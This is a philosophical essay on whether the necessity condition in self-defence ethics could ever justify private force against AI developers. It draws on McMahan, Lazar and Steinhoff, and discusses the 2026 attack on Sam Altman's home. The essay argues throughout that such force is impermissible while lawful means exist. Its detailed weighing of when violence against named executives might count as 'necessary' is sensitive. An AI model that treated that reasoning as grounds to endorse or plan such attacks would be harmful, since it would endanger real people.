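# The necessity condition, lawful alternatives and defensive force against AI developers

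## Defensive force and the dispute over AI developers

Philosophers use "defensive force" to mean harm that someone does to a person or to property in order to avert a threat to themselves or others. Law and ordinary morality both permit it within limits, and almost no one except strict pacifists rejects it outright. People generally agree that there are limits, but explaining them has proved much harder.

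The ethics of self-defence has recently been applied to AI developers. Some researchers, activists and members of the public believe that companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are building AI systems that could kill everyone. Most people who act on this belief use lawful means: regulation, litigation, advocacy, international agreements and persuasion. (Force that a state uses under law also counts as lawful.) A very few have used private force, meaning force by individuals or groups without legal authority, or have alarmed others by seeming about to use it. Whether the ethics of self-defence could ever support private force here depends heavily on its necessity condition, which is easiest to understand through a case unrelated to AI.

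### A plain case of self-defence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) opens with a man who is trying to kill another because he is jealous of the other's success. The victim can save his own life only by killing the attacker. Hardly anyone thinks he must let himself die. Philosophers usually place four conditions on defensive force, and this case meets all of them:

- There is an unjustified threat. The victim has done nothing to forfeit his right to life, and no greater good requires his death.
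- There is a reason to favour the victim over the attacker. One of the two will die, their lives are worth the same, and something has to explain why the attacker should be the one to bear the cost.
- The force meets the requirement of proportionality, which means that the harm done is not excessive compared with the harm it averts.
- The force meets the necessity condition: no less harmful option would do well enough at averting the threat. (What "well enough" means takes some work, which comes next.)

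Each condition can fail while the others hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is about to slap a guest for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, where the guest can prevent the slap only by killing her. The threat is unjustified, the woman is at fault, and nothing gentler will stop her, but killing her would be gravely wrong because death is far out of proportion to a slap. The jealous attacker is also at fault, and killing him would be proportionate to the murder he intends. But if the victim can keep him out by locking a door, the victim may not kill him, because the killing is unnecessary.

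The size of a threat can't settle whether force is permissible. A graver threat makes more harm proportionate, but force is still unnecessary if a less harmful alternative, such as locking a door, would stop the threat.

### Liability and the lesser evil

The reason to favour the victim is usually that the attacker is liable to defensive harm. A person is liable when, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be harmed in order to avert a threat. (Some philosophers say instead that the right never covered such cases.) In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) asks what someone who does not deserve to die must have done for killing him not to wrong him.

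The words "does not deserve" matter here because McMahan distinguishes liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when no one's life depends on it. Liability gives no such reason. It removes an objection to harming someone when the harm would protect a victim, so it does not support harming anyone once nobody needs protecting, whether as punishment or revenge.

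McMahan gives the example of a villain who pulls the trigger of a gun that both he and his victim reasonably but wrongly believe is loaded. The villain may well be liable, since he is culpably trying to kill. But his liability is not enough to justify killing him if doing so would be pointless, and here it would be, because he is harmless. On this view, a victim who shoots him first is excused but not justified. Other philosophers base justification on what the victim reasonably believes, and would consider this victim justified. Both sides agree that a victim who *knew* the gun was empty would be wrong to shoot.

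A different kind of justification, which philosophers call a lesser-evil justification, does not depend on the conduct of the person harmed. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it down a side-track where it will kill one workman. Many people think the bystander may do this, even though the workman has done nothing wrong and keeps his right to life. This justification is much harder to obtain. Because the bystander infringes the workman's right, the good has to exceed the harm by a wide margin, and a small net gain in lives is not enough. Many people also think that someone owes compensation for such a death, and some philosophers hold that the workman could permissibly resist. The jealous attacker, by contrast, has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. Lesser-evil reasoning also could not explain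 why the victim may kill the attacker, since one person dies either way.

People who argue for force against AI developers tend to conflate these two justifications. "They brought it on themselves" is an appeal to liability, while "a few lives against billions" is an appeal to the lesser evil, which would also apply to a blameless person. Both justifications require that the force be necessary. A lesser-evil justification permits someone to infringe a right only if that is necessary to achieve the greater good. If the bystander could stop the trolley, he would not be justified in steering it into the workman.

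Violence also tends to harm people other than its intended victims. McMahan therefore distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits harm to people who are liable to it, from wide proportionality, which limits harm to people who are not. Wide proportionality is far stricter because bystanders keep their full right against harm. An attack on a company or household would endanger neighbours, relatives, guards and staff who had no part in building AI, and an executive's guilt, if there were any, would not make harming those people easier to justify.

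### What the argument grants about AI developers

The discussion below assumes, for the sake of argument, that some AI developers impose an unjustified catastrophic risk on everyone else and that some of the people responsible may be liable to defensive harm. Many people dispute both claims.

People dispute both how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and whether its benefits justify the risk. Far narrower claims are also contested. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI because the company's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to the Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that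 every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if the state won, a lawsuit over one past cyberattack would not establish the much larger claim that the AI industry may end human life.

Whether developers are liable depends partly on which theory of liability is right. On the culpability account, only someone blameworthy for an unjust threat can be liable. Many people who build AI sincerely believe that careful companies at the frontier make the outcome safer, and if that belief is reasonable, they are not liable on this account. McMahan defends a wider view on which moral responsibility is enough. His example is a conscientious driver who maintains his car and drives alertly, but loses control in a freak accident and veers toward a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but McMahan thinks he is liable because he chose to set a dangerous object in motion for his own purposes, knowing that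 this posed a tiny risk to others. AI developers who acknowledge grave dangers in their technology and build it anyway seem to fit that description at least as well.

But the driver's liability is itself one of the more disputed claims in the field. The philosopher Jonathan Quong denies it, arguing that the benefits of letting people drive prudently justify the practice, so nobody has a right that others refrain from prudent driving. A defender of AI development could similarly argue that benefits to medicine, science and growth justify it, provided that developers are prudent. A critic could reply that a pedestrian endangered by a car also gains from living among cars, while a risk of extinction falls on billions of people who never agreed to it, and extinction would leave no one to enjoy the benefits. Quong's argument probably does not cover AI development if the risk is large, but it might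 if the risk is very small, so the dispute about liability depends on the dispute about the size of the risk.

A great many people contribute to a frontier AI model, including investors, suppliers and customers. Several philosophers, McMahan among them, hold that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to defensive killing, and the same reasoning would exempt most employees of an AI company. One case against this reasoning involves a man held down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, when 100 litres are enough to drown him. No single litre makes the difference, but many people think the victim could kill a helper if he had no other way to escape. The helpers know they are helping to drown him, though, which puts them in a very different position from an engineer who expects her work to cure diseases, even if she is wrong.

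The harm from AI also lies in the future and depends on things that may never happen. McMahan asks whether someone who now intends to kill later, or to kill only if certain conditions are met, is already liable, and he calls such questions crucial to the ethics of preventive defence. AI developers are even further from the standard case of an attacker, since they don't intend to kill anyone.

Granting that AI developers are liable, despite these doubts, concedes a lot to the advocate of force. It can be granted because the necessity condition protects liable people too. The jealous attacker is as liable as anyone could be, but his victim still may not kill him if locking the door would stop him. Someone who thinks that AI developers are not liable has a further and more basic objection to private force against them.

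### "If you really believed it"

People who say that AI could cause human extinction often hear that if they really believed it, they would be using violence to stop it. Sceptics say this to discredit them, arguing that people who respond by writing papers and holding placards can't mean what they say. Others accept that the belief is sincere and use the same argument to goad them, asking why they still bother with petitions.

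The sceptic argues that people who do not use violence against AI developers must not believe in the threat, while the goader argues that people who do believe in it should use violence. Both arguments assume that belief in the threat leads to force, so both fail if that assumption is wrong.

The premise that AI may kill everyone doesn't address most of the conditions on defensive force. It concerns the size of a threat, and perhaps whether the threat is unjustified. The size of the threat matters to proportionality, but less than it appears to, because proportionality compares the harm an act does with the harm that the act itself averts. The billions of lives at stake therefore couldn't help justify an attack that left the risk unchanged. (Whether private force would reduce the risk at all is a separate question, and there are strong reasons to think that it would not.) The premise also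 leaves open whether a law, a court or a treaty could avert the threat, so a person can be certain of the danger and equally certain that lawful means could prevent it.

The sceptic's complaint has some merit. Someone who claims to expect the end of humanity and does nothing about it gives others a reason to doubt the claim. But a sincere believer would be expected to make a serious effort, and lawful effort can be extremely serious. During the Cold War, a great many people thought nuclear war likely enough to dread. They marched, lobbied and argued for arms treaties, and few observers concluded from this that their fear was insincere.

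### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

The retort has become less hypothetical. In November 2025 Stop AI, a protest group that wants a ban on artificial superintelligence, announced that it had expelled one of its former leaders. The group said he had assaulted a fellow member in a dispute over money and renounced nonviolence, and that it feared he might harm employees of AI companies. It disavowed his actions and said it had warned the police. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices for a time. The warnings concerned what he might do and are not evidence that he attacked any company.

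On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction*, 2026). Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to the city to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He also faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, to which he pleaded not guilty in May (Newsday, 2026).

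His lawyers dispute the prosecutors' account of why it happened. At his first appearance in state court, his public defender blamed a mental health crisis and accused prosecutors of overcharging him, according to PBS News' *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney called the attack targeted. By the hearing on 8 July, the defence was describing acute psychosis and said he was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but his lawyers were not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet decided what he did or why. Anyone who cites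 the case as proof of where fear of AI leads, or as an example to follow, relies on a motive that the defence contests.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, condemned the attack within days. The Decoder had at first described the accused as a likely follower of the group. PauseAI replied that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. Its moderators had once warned him over an ambiguous message and banned him after the attack. "Violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for," the organisation wrote. It added that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone when they have no peaceful channels. Altman wrote that fear of AI is valid and asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric.

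PauseAI's statement rejects violence against anyone, whatever the alternatives, so the necessity condition doesn't arise. That is enough for a pacifist, but most people think the victim of the jealous attacker may kill him when there is no other way. To reject private force against AI developers while granting that some are liable, they need to know what "no other way" requires.

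## What the necessity condition requires

Many people would take "no other way" to mean that a defender must use the least harmful means that will stop the attack. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, starts from roughly that definition and revises it each time a counterexample shows it to be wrong. His final version is more complicated, mainly because a defender rarely has two options that work equally well.

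### Building the definition

On the simplest definition, harm is necessary if and only if the defender could not avert the threat by inflicting less harm on the attacker. If he can save his life either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg, he must break her leg.

The simple definition counts only harm to the attacker. Suppose the defender can stop her by shooting her in the arm or in the leg. Both wounds would be equally bad for her, but a shot at her leg might also hit a bystander. He should aim at her arm, yet the two shots are equally good under the simple definition. Lazar argues that proportionality doesn't explain why he should spare the bystander, using a case in which the defender is protecting nine other people as well as himself. Harming one bystander as a side effect of saving ten people might well be proportionate, but it would still be wrong if a shot at the attacker's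 arm would save the same ten. The necessity condition therefore has to cover harm to everyone.

The necessity condition can't simply add up the harms. Suppose a defender can stop an attacker by wounding her arm, or by shooting her leg, which would also injure a bystander. The arm wound might hurt the attacker more than the leg shot would hurt her and the bystander combined. If the harms were just totalled, the defender would then have to shoot her leg and let the bystander suffer for the attacker's benefit. Lazar avoids this by counting "morally weighted harm", in which harm to a liable person counts for less than the same harm to a defender or a bystander. McMahan gives a similar case in *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016), where a victim can stop a murderer by breaking his arm, or in a way that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. She should break the arm, even though a broken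 finger is the smaller injury.

The discount is limited. In another of McMahan's cases, the victim can either kill the murderer or stop him in a way that doesn't harm him but gives a bystander a painful bruise. McMahan thinks she should choose the second option. Similarly, a law that restricts AI development costs money and delays useful products, and some of these burdens fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Those burdens count against the law, but they don't automatically make killing a liable person the better option.

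A defender also acts on limited knowledge. Lazar imagines one who can either shoot his attacker dead or press a hidden button under his desk that raises an impenetrable barrier between them. He doesn't know about the button and has no reason to suspect it exists, so he shoots. Another defender aims at his attacker's leg to spare her life, but the bullet cuts an artery and she dies. By a fluke, a shot to her head would not have killed her. A third could shoot his attacker without endangering anyone else, but he throws a grenade at her while a bystander is standing beside her, and by luck both survive.

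If necessity depended on all the facts, the two shootings would be unnecessary and the grenade necessary, which seems backwards. Counting all the facts would also rule out nearly all lethal self-defence, because someone who knew exactly where to aim could almost always disable an attacker without killing her. Lazar therefore makes the condition evidence-relative, so that it depends on what a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would believe. He also counts the harm that an option risks, not the harm it turns out to cause.

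A defender may be completely convinced that regulation and litigation against AI companies are hopeless, but that doesn't make force necessary unless a reasonable person with the same evidence would agree. Lazar leaves open exactly what makes a belief reasonable, so hard cases remain arguable. But everyone knows that legislatures and courts exist, so a defender can't reasonably overlook them as alternatives.

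The hardest problem is that options have different chances of success. Suppose a defender can try to save his life by disarming his attacker, which would break one of her ribs and has a 0.5 chance of working, or by shooting her dead, which has a 0.9 chance. The definition so far requires him to disarm her, because that could avert the threat and risks less harm. It would require this even if disarming her had only a 0.1 chance of working, so it gives no weight to how much more likely he is to survive if he shoots.

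Lazar considers several repairs:

- The defender could choose the least harmful option whose chance of success clears some minimum. But any particular minimum would be arbitrary.
- The defender could take the best chance that proportionality allows, and avoid only harm that doesn't improve it. But if disarming had a 0.85 chance and shooting a 0.9 chance, he could then kill his attacker for the sake of an extra 0.05.
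- The defender could choose the least harmful option among those with similar chances. International law has a rule like this for attacks that endanger civilians. But someone has to decide how similar is similar enough, and the same kind of counterexample reappears at the boundary.

Lazar concludes that no threshold works, and that the defender has to compare his options two at a time, considering harm and protection together. In his final definition, harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge, for every less harmful alternative, that the extra protection the harm gives the victims justifies the extra morally weighted harm it risks. Doing nothing is normally one of the alternatives.

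In the disarming case, the question is whether an extra 0.4 chance of survival justifies killing the attacker instead of breaking her rib. Lazar offers no formula for this, but an example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the victim's death counts as 100 units of harm, the attacker's death as 30 (because she is liable) and her broken rib as 1. Shooting her inflicts 29 more units than disarming her but averts 40 more (90 instead of 50), so it is necessary. If disarming had a 0.85 chance of saving the victim, shooting would avert only 5 more units and would be unnecessary. Someone who counts the attacker's death as 60 would call shooting unnecessary even in the original case. People who agree about the odds can therefore still disagree about necessity, because they discount the attacker's life differently.

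### What the comparison implies

McMahan independently reached much the same view, which he calls the trade-off interpretation. He imagines ten culpable people who are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party could kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving the 100, or kill just one of them, which would certainly save the 100 but would also kill two bystanders. The second option is more effective and kills fewer people, and killing the two bystanders might be proportionate, since 100 lives are at stake. McMahan still thinks the third party should accept the slightly lower chance and spare the bystanders, so on his view the most effective option can be unnecessary.

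McMahan also suggests a way to make such comparisons. The defender takes the milder option as given and asks whether the greater harm would be proportionate to whatever the milder option would fail to prevent. If a victim can stop a murderer without killing him but would get a painful bruise, killing him would only save her from the bruise, which cannot justify killing. If the milder option would leave her with two broken legs, killing him might be necessary. McMahan concedes that the method could mislead when there are three or more options, because the first might be better than the second, and the second better than the third, without the first being better than the third.

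When his method is applied to AI, the relevant harm is the part of the extinction risk that lawful means would leave in place, and force can be necessary only if it would remove some of that part. An advocate of force typically weighs an attack against extinction itself, as if the alternative were that nobody did anything. Lazar also points out that any increase in the chance of saving lives counts for more when more lives are at stake. Someone would therefore have an argument for an attack if they believed it would make extinction even slightly less likely than lawful means alone would, but not if they expected it to make no difference or to make things worse.

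More than one option can pass the comparison. Suppose the defender can shoot his attacker dead, behead her with a sword or break her arm. Shooting is the most likely to work, and the other two are equally likely to work. Shooting her can be necessary because it protects him better than breaking her arm. Breaking her arm is also necessary because it protects him better than doing nothing. Beheading her is not necessary because it does far more harm than breaking her arm and is no more likely to work. The defender may shoot her, or, if he is reluctant to kill, break her arm and accept a lower chance of survival.

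The necessity condition permits force but doesn't require it. So even if someone who asks why believers aren't using violence could show that force was necessary, they would not have shown that believers had to use it. McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to defend a victim is not always permitted to choose the milder option if it would leave the victim with broken legs, though he leaves the question open. But a duty of this kind would still be a duty to use permissible means.

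### Working through the numbers

To compare options, Lazar reduces each to a pair of numbers, the morally weighted harm it inflicts and the morally weighted harm it averts for the victims, minus any side harms to them. Suppose a defender can choose between [10, 10] and [11, 10]. Even the simplest definition of necessity rules out the second option, because it inflicts one more unit of harm and averts no more.

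Now suppose he can choose between [10, 10] and [15, 14]. Someone who cared only about the victims would prefer the second option, since it averts 14 units of harm instead of 10. But it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more. One of those five units is superfluous, just like the extra unit in [11, 10], so the option fails. The guilt of the person harmed doesn't change this, because the numbers already include the discount for liability. An option of [15, 16] would pass, because it inflicts five more units of harm but averts six more.

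The weights depend on how sure the defender is that the other conditions hold. With an ordinary murderer, he can be nearly certain that the threat is unjustified and that the attacker is responsible for it. If the threat might be justified, or the target might not be liable, then harm to the target counts for more and averting the threat may count for less. In the invented example, the death of a liable attacker counted as 30. If the death of someone who isn't liable counts as 100, and the defender is only half sure that the attacker is liable, her death counts as 65. Shooting her is then no longer necessary when disarming her has a 0.5 chance of working. In extreme cases, Lazar writes, doubt could rule out force altogether and leave the defender with nonviolent means, "even if they are highly unlikely to succeed."

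Lazar's main example is soldiers. They rarely know whether their side's cause is just or how much a particular enemy has contributed to the war, and killing that enemy will probably do little to win it. Lazar argues that holding soldiers to the standard for individual self-defence would forbid most killing in war, and he thinks war must have a more permissive standard. A private person considering an attack on an AI developer would have similar doubts about how great the threat is, whether the expected benefits of AI justify it, who is responsible for it and whether harming any one person would reduce it. But he would be acting as an individual, so the more permissive standard would not obviously apply to him.

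### Necessity and proportionality

People often confuse necessity with proportionality because both compare options. Proportionality compares an option with doing no harm, while necessity compares it with every other option actually available to the defender. In Lazar's clearest case, an attacker is about to break the defender's wrist while the defender's foot is on a pressure pad. If he leaves his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker. If he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot satisfies the necessity condition because it protects his wrist equally well and does less harm. But it is still disproportionate, because a year in hospital is far too much harm to inflict to save a wrist. Lazar thinks the defender should lift his foot because that is the lesser wrong, but that doing so isn't justified self-defence.

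Defensive force can be necessary but disproportionate only when the defender has no proportionate option. If he could press the pad harder and merely give the attacker a headache, putting her in hospital would be unnecessary as well as disproportionate. People considering violence against an AI developer always have the proportionate option of doing no harm, so any violence that satisfied the necessity condition would also have to be proportionate.

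An act can be unnecessary without being disproportionate. [11, 10] and [15, 14] are unnecessary and disproportionate, since they inflict more harm than they avert. [4, 10] and [9, 12] are both proportionate, since each averts more harm than it inflicts, but [9, 12] is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units of harm than [4, 10] and averts only two more. Proving that an attack would prevent more harm than it caused therefore proves only that it might be permissible if there were no better option.

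Some philosophers think these comparisons should include more than harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzanne Uniacke has suggested that proportionality should also give weight to preventing a wrong. Rescuers might then be justified in causing more incidental harm to save people from an arsonist's fire than from a fire started by lightning. If she is right, and if building dangerous AI wrongs the people it endangers, then more force against developers could be proportionate than the harm alone would suggest. But that force might still be unnecessary, because a law that stopped a company from imposing the risk would prevent the same wrong as an attack, without killing anyone.

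The comparison might also include too few alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has time to save either Alice or Vicky, but not both. The only way to save Alice is to kill her attacker, while a loud noise would scare Vicky's attacker away. The person therefore has to kill to save Alice, but could save a life without killing. Kieran Oberman and others conclude that the necessity condition must also cover other ways of doing equal or greater good. On that view, someone thinking of violence against AI developers would have to consider lawful work on other threats to life as well as lawful work on AI.

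### The success condition

Some philosophers also accept a success condition, which requires defensive force to have a reasonable prospect of averting the threat. Lazar's definition of necessity sets no minimum chance of success, and he regards any fixed figure as at best a useful rule of thumb. Instead, the chance of success matters when comparing the force with the alternatives. An attack that inflicts 30 units of harm and averts none is worse than doing nothing, so it is unnecessary. A small chance can be enough if the force inflicts little harm, or if a great many lives are at stake and no milder option would protect them equally well.

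Daniel Statman has raised a famous difficulty for both conditions. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from him, a man named Wayne is in a shelter surrounded by people who have come to kill him, and no help is coming. He could shoot one or two of them, but the others would still kill him. Shooting them seems unnecessary, since a harm that can't achieve an end can't be necessary for it. So it seems he should submit, which strikes many people as absurd. Statman answers that Wayne can still defend his honour. Others suggest that he is protesting against the wrong, punishing the attackers or giving them what they deserve.

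In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, Steinhoff (2015) rejects the success condition. He gives the example of a rape victim who bites and scratches her attacker although she knows it won't stop him. She is plainly defending herself, and Steinhoff thinks self-defence aims at resisting an attack, even if resistance has no hope of preventing the harm. McMahan, by contrast, holds that nobody can be liable to harm that would be wholly ineffective, because liability concerns how to distribute harm that someone has to suffer.

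Wayne's situation differs from that of a person who thinks an AI catastrophe is now unavoidable. Wayne can only shoot or submit. The necessity condition applies even when the point of violence is to protest or to assert one's dignity, and people can protest against an AI company without hurting anyone. Wayne is also shooting people who are trying to kill him, whereas developers are not attacking anyone in that sense. Whether defensive force may answer a threat that is not about to happen is the problem of imminence. Rejecting the success condition removes one objection to futile violence but leaves the necessity condition in place.

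### Does unnecessary force wrong a liable person?

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with unnecessary force when its target is liable. The dispute matters because liability normally leaves an attacker with no complaint and no permission to fight back (Lang 2017, *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*). If force against a liable developer is unnecessary, it isn't obvious whether either consequence still follows.

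The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with a gunman who chases his victim to the edge of a cliff. The victim has a gun, but he could also parachute to safety at little risk. He shouldn't shoot, but it is less clear whether shooting would wrong the gunman.

McMahan holds that necessity is internal to liability, so nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm. Liability settles who should suffer harm when someone has to, and if the victim can escape unharmed, nobody has to. McMahan allows that there may be exceptions. If a milder option is just as effective, a threatener can't be liable to the greater harm. But if the milder option is somewhat less likely to work and is preferable only because it does much less harm, the threatener might remain liable to the greater harm even though inflicting it would be wrong.

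Awkwardly, this view seems to permit the gunman to shoot back. If he isn't liable, then a victim who ignores the parachute and shoots is threatening him unjustly. McMahan and Kaila Draper reply that the gunman is more responsible than the victim for the fact that somebody must be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reply unclear, because the victim is the one who chose not to jump.

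Externalists hold that a person's liability depends on what he has done and not on the defender's options. A gunman who is trying to murder someone is therefore liable, and shooting him doesn't wrong him even if it is unnecessary. Externalists still think the victim must not shoot in that case, because unnecessary harm is bad even when it wrongs nobody in particular. Helen Frowe defends a narrower version, on which a person is liable only to proportionate harm that is actually a means of averting the threat.

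Externalism becomes less attractive when the threatener has made an honest mistake. Suppose a homeowner is about to shoot an innocent man because she reasonably mistakes him for his twin, an escaped murderer. If he can save himself by stepping aside but kills her instead, she seems to have a complaint against him, and it seems too weak to say only that something bad has happened.

Joanna Mary Firth and Jonathan Quong try to keep the advantages of both views. They think that a culpable attacker forfeits one right against harm but keeps a humanitarian right to protection from serious harm when others can provide it at little burden to themselves. The gunman keeps this right, so shooting him when the victim could easily jump would violate it. Anyone who applies their view to AI has to ask how great a burden relying on lawful means would be. The time and money that campaigning takes are modest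 compared with a life. But if relying on lawful means left people in much greater danger, sparing the developer would no longer be a small burden, and his humanitarian right might not protect him.

Quong has since described the claim as a right to rescue. Suppose a defender could stop a murderer by blowing off one of his arms, but blows off all four limbs. On Quong's account, the defender has failed to rescue three limbs that he could have rescued without sacrificing anything. *Rescue and Necessity*, a reply to Quong, uses counterexamples to argue that this misdescribes the wrong. Most people would think the defender had maimed someone needlessly, and maiming is usually much worse than failing to rescue. Steinhoff objects to an earlier step in the theory, arguing in *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm* that the distinction between the two rights is spurious.

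Steinhoff's own view depends on whether the aggressor is to blame. An innocent aggressor loses only his right against necessary force. A culpable aggressor also loses his right against force that is proportionate but unnecessary. He is using unnecessary violence himself, so by a principle of reciprocity he has little standing to complain. Steinhoff denies that liability alone ever makes force permissible, so this is not a licence for violence against guilty people. If Bill shoots Jill in the arm because he hates her, he acts wrongly even if she was about to murder someone and only his shot could have stopped her. Bill didn't know about the murder, so for all he knew he was simply shooting somebody.

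Steinhoff instead bases the necessity condition on the protection of innocent people. Defenders make mistakes and hurt innocent people, so they must take fair precautions against harming them unnecessarily. His version of the condition is harsh on aggressors, since defenders don't have to find, or even reasonably believe they have found, literally the least harmful means. But they may not use force they know is unnecessary, even against someone who is plainly guilty.

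This rationale applies especially to the AI case, because precautions matter more when mistakes are more likely. A victim facing a gunman is unlikely to be wrong about who is trying to kill him. A person who holds an executive or a researcher responsible for a future catastrophe could easily be wrong about the catastrophe, that person's part in it, or who else will be present during an attack.

The table applies these views to a case where someone attacks an AI developer even though lawful means would work well enough. For the sake of argument, the developer is liable in the ordinary sense. "Probably" marks an inference from the view.

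| View | Does the attack wrong the developer? | May the developer fight back? | Does the developer have a claim to compensation? | Is the attack permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan | Yes, with possible exceptions | Disputed | Probably | No |
| Standard externalism | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Frowe's externalism | Only if it is disproportionate or could not avert the threat | Only in those cases | Probably only in those cases | No |
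| Firth and Quong | Yes, if sparing the developer costs others little | Probably | Probably | No |
| Steinhoff, culpable developer | Not if the force is proportionate | Probably not | No | No |
| Steinhoff, innocent developer | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |

The views agree about whether the attack is permissible but about little else. The answers least favourable to the developer depend on assumptions that may well be false. On Frowe's view, he is protected if attacking him would not reduce the risk from AI. On Steinhoff's view, he is protected if he reasonably believes his work makes people safer, because he would then be at most an innocent aggressor. McMahan's reason for denying that the gunman may shoot back is weaker when applied to a developer, who is not trying to kill anyone and whose attacker could have used lawful means.

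Even standard externalism would not help an attacker much. It bars the developer from harming his attacker in self-defence, but he could still run away, lock the door or call the police. The police could act because the attack is impermissible, whether or not the developer has a right of self-defence. Bystanders such as guards and neighbours could resist the attack on any of these views, and would have a claim to compensation if injured.

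Daniel Schwartz argues that a defender can violate the necessity condition and still act permissibly. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the victim of an attempted murder owns a Taser that would stop his attacker without killing him. He deliberately destroys it, and then he can save himself only by shooting the attacker dead. Schwartz accepts that this killing may violate the necessity condition, since the victim himself got rid of the milder option. But he argues that it could still be justified as the lesser evil, because killing an attacker to save a life is less bad than murder, which achieves nothing valuable. Jonas Haeg objects that the victim also seems permitted to kill several murderous attackers, and several deaths would hardly be a lesser evil than one. Schwartz's argument applies only after the Taser is gone, so it doesn't justify shooting the attacker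 while the defender could still use the Taser.

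## When a lawful means counts as an available alternative

The necessity condition compares defensive force with the defender's alternatives, so whether force meets the condition can depend on what counts as an alternative. If lobbying a legislature counts, an attack on an AI company has to be better than lobbying. If it doesn't count, perhaps because no single person can make a legislature act, the attack only has to be better than doing nothing.

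Lazar's definition of necessity suggests four criteria, though he doesn't set them out as a list. An option is an alternative if:

- the defender can take it in the time he has, and a reasonable person with his evidence would know that he can;
- it risks less morally weighted harm than the force would;
- it has some prospect of averting the threat;
- other people can fairly expect him to bear its cost.

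An option's chance of success and its burden on the defender are matters of degree, and he mostly weighs them when he compares his options. An option with a poor chance of success is still an alternative, though force may compare better. The last two criteria exclude only options with no chance of success, which are no better than doing nothing, and options so burdensome that nobody could expect a victim to bear them for an attacker's sake.

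A lawful means can be available to a defender who is unwilling to use it. A man who despises the police and refuses to call them could still have called them. How much a defender ought to know about his alternatives depends on how long he has to find out. Lazar's defender has no time to search for a hidden button with an attacker in the room, but a person who spends weeks planning an attack on a company has time to learn which bills, lawsuits and campaigns exist.

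### Retreat and calling the police

According to *Retreating from Necessity*, a University of Reading abstract for a talk, philosophers usually take the necessity condition to forbid a defender from standing her ground when she can safely retreat. Safe retreat easily satisfies the first three criteria. It does the attacker no harm, and it averts the threat if he can't follow.

What the defender must give up varies much more. If a woman can avoid a man who means to kill her by taking a longer road home, killing him is plainly unnecessary. But suppose she could escape him only by moving abroad under a new name and never seeing her family again. On McMahan's trade-off method, the question is whether killing him would be proportionate to the loss of her home and family. Many people would say it would, if nobody else could stop him.

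Some people object to requiring victims to make even a modest retreat, because this lets aggressors decide where everyone else may go. Many American states have removed the legal duty to retreat from places where a person has a right to be, so the law there permits some force that the necessity condition, as philosophers usually read it, morally forbids. The dispute matters little for AI, because nobody can retreat from a threat to everyone on Earth.

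Calling the police is a closer parallel, since it means asking a public authority to deal with the threat. Suppose an attacker is breaking down a door that will hold for ten minutes, and the police can arrive in five. The victim should call them and wait. If the door will hold for only two minutes, calling them won't save him. He may still have a better plan than shooting at once, such as calling, hiding and keeping his gun in case the attacker finds him. The alternatives therefore include plans made up of several steps, and a plan that keeps force in reserve gives up very little. (If waiting would make later force useless, it gives up a lot more. Whether AI progress has that effect is a separate question about time.)

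### Means that depend on other people

Most lawful means against AI companies work only if legislators, judges or voters agree, but they can still be available alternatives. A campaigner can't pass a law and a plaintiff can't decide his own case, but they can campaign or sue, with some chance of success. Similarly, a victim behind a door can't arrest his attacker, and the police might choose not to come, but nobody thinks this entitles him to shoot while he has time to call them.

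The success of force, like that of lobbying, can depend on other people's choices. Shooting the jealous attacker stops him whatever anyone else decides, but attacking an AI developer would stop AI development only if colleagues, investors, rival companies and governments responded by stopping. So anyone who rules out lobbying because it depends on other people's decisions would have to rule out violence against the developer for the same reason.

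A legislature may also have rejected a proposal. That lowers its odds of passing next time, but not to zero, because legislators change their minds and lose elections. The problem of blocked institutions includes the question of how low the odds can fall before lawful means no longer protect anyone.

Some means are available to a group but not to a single person. Suppose three bystanders could overpower an attacker together, but none of them could do it alone. A bystander may not shoot if the other two are ready to help, because he can join them. If they refuse, he can't overpower the attacker, and shooting might be necessary for him even though the three together had a gentler option. A treaty between governments is similar. No individual can sign one, but an individual can join the many people already pressing for it.

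An advocate of force is right to compare what he himself can do by attacking with what he can do by joining a campaign. One more member makes very little difference to a large campaign, so he might argue that an attack would do more. But the campaign will continue without him, so the comparison must include its chance of success in both cases.

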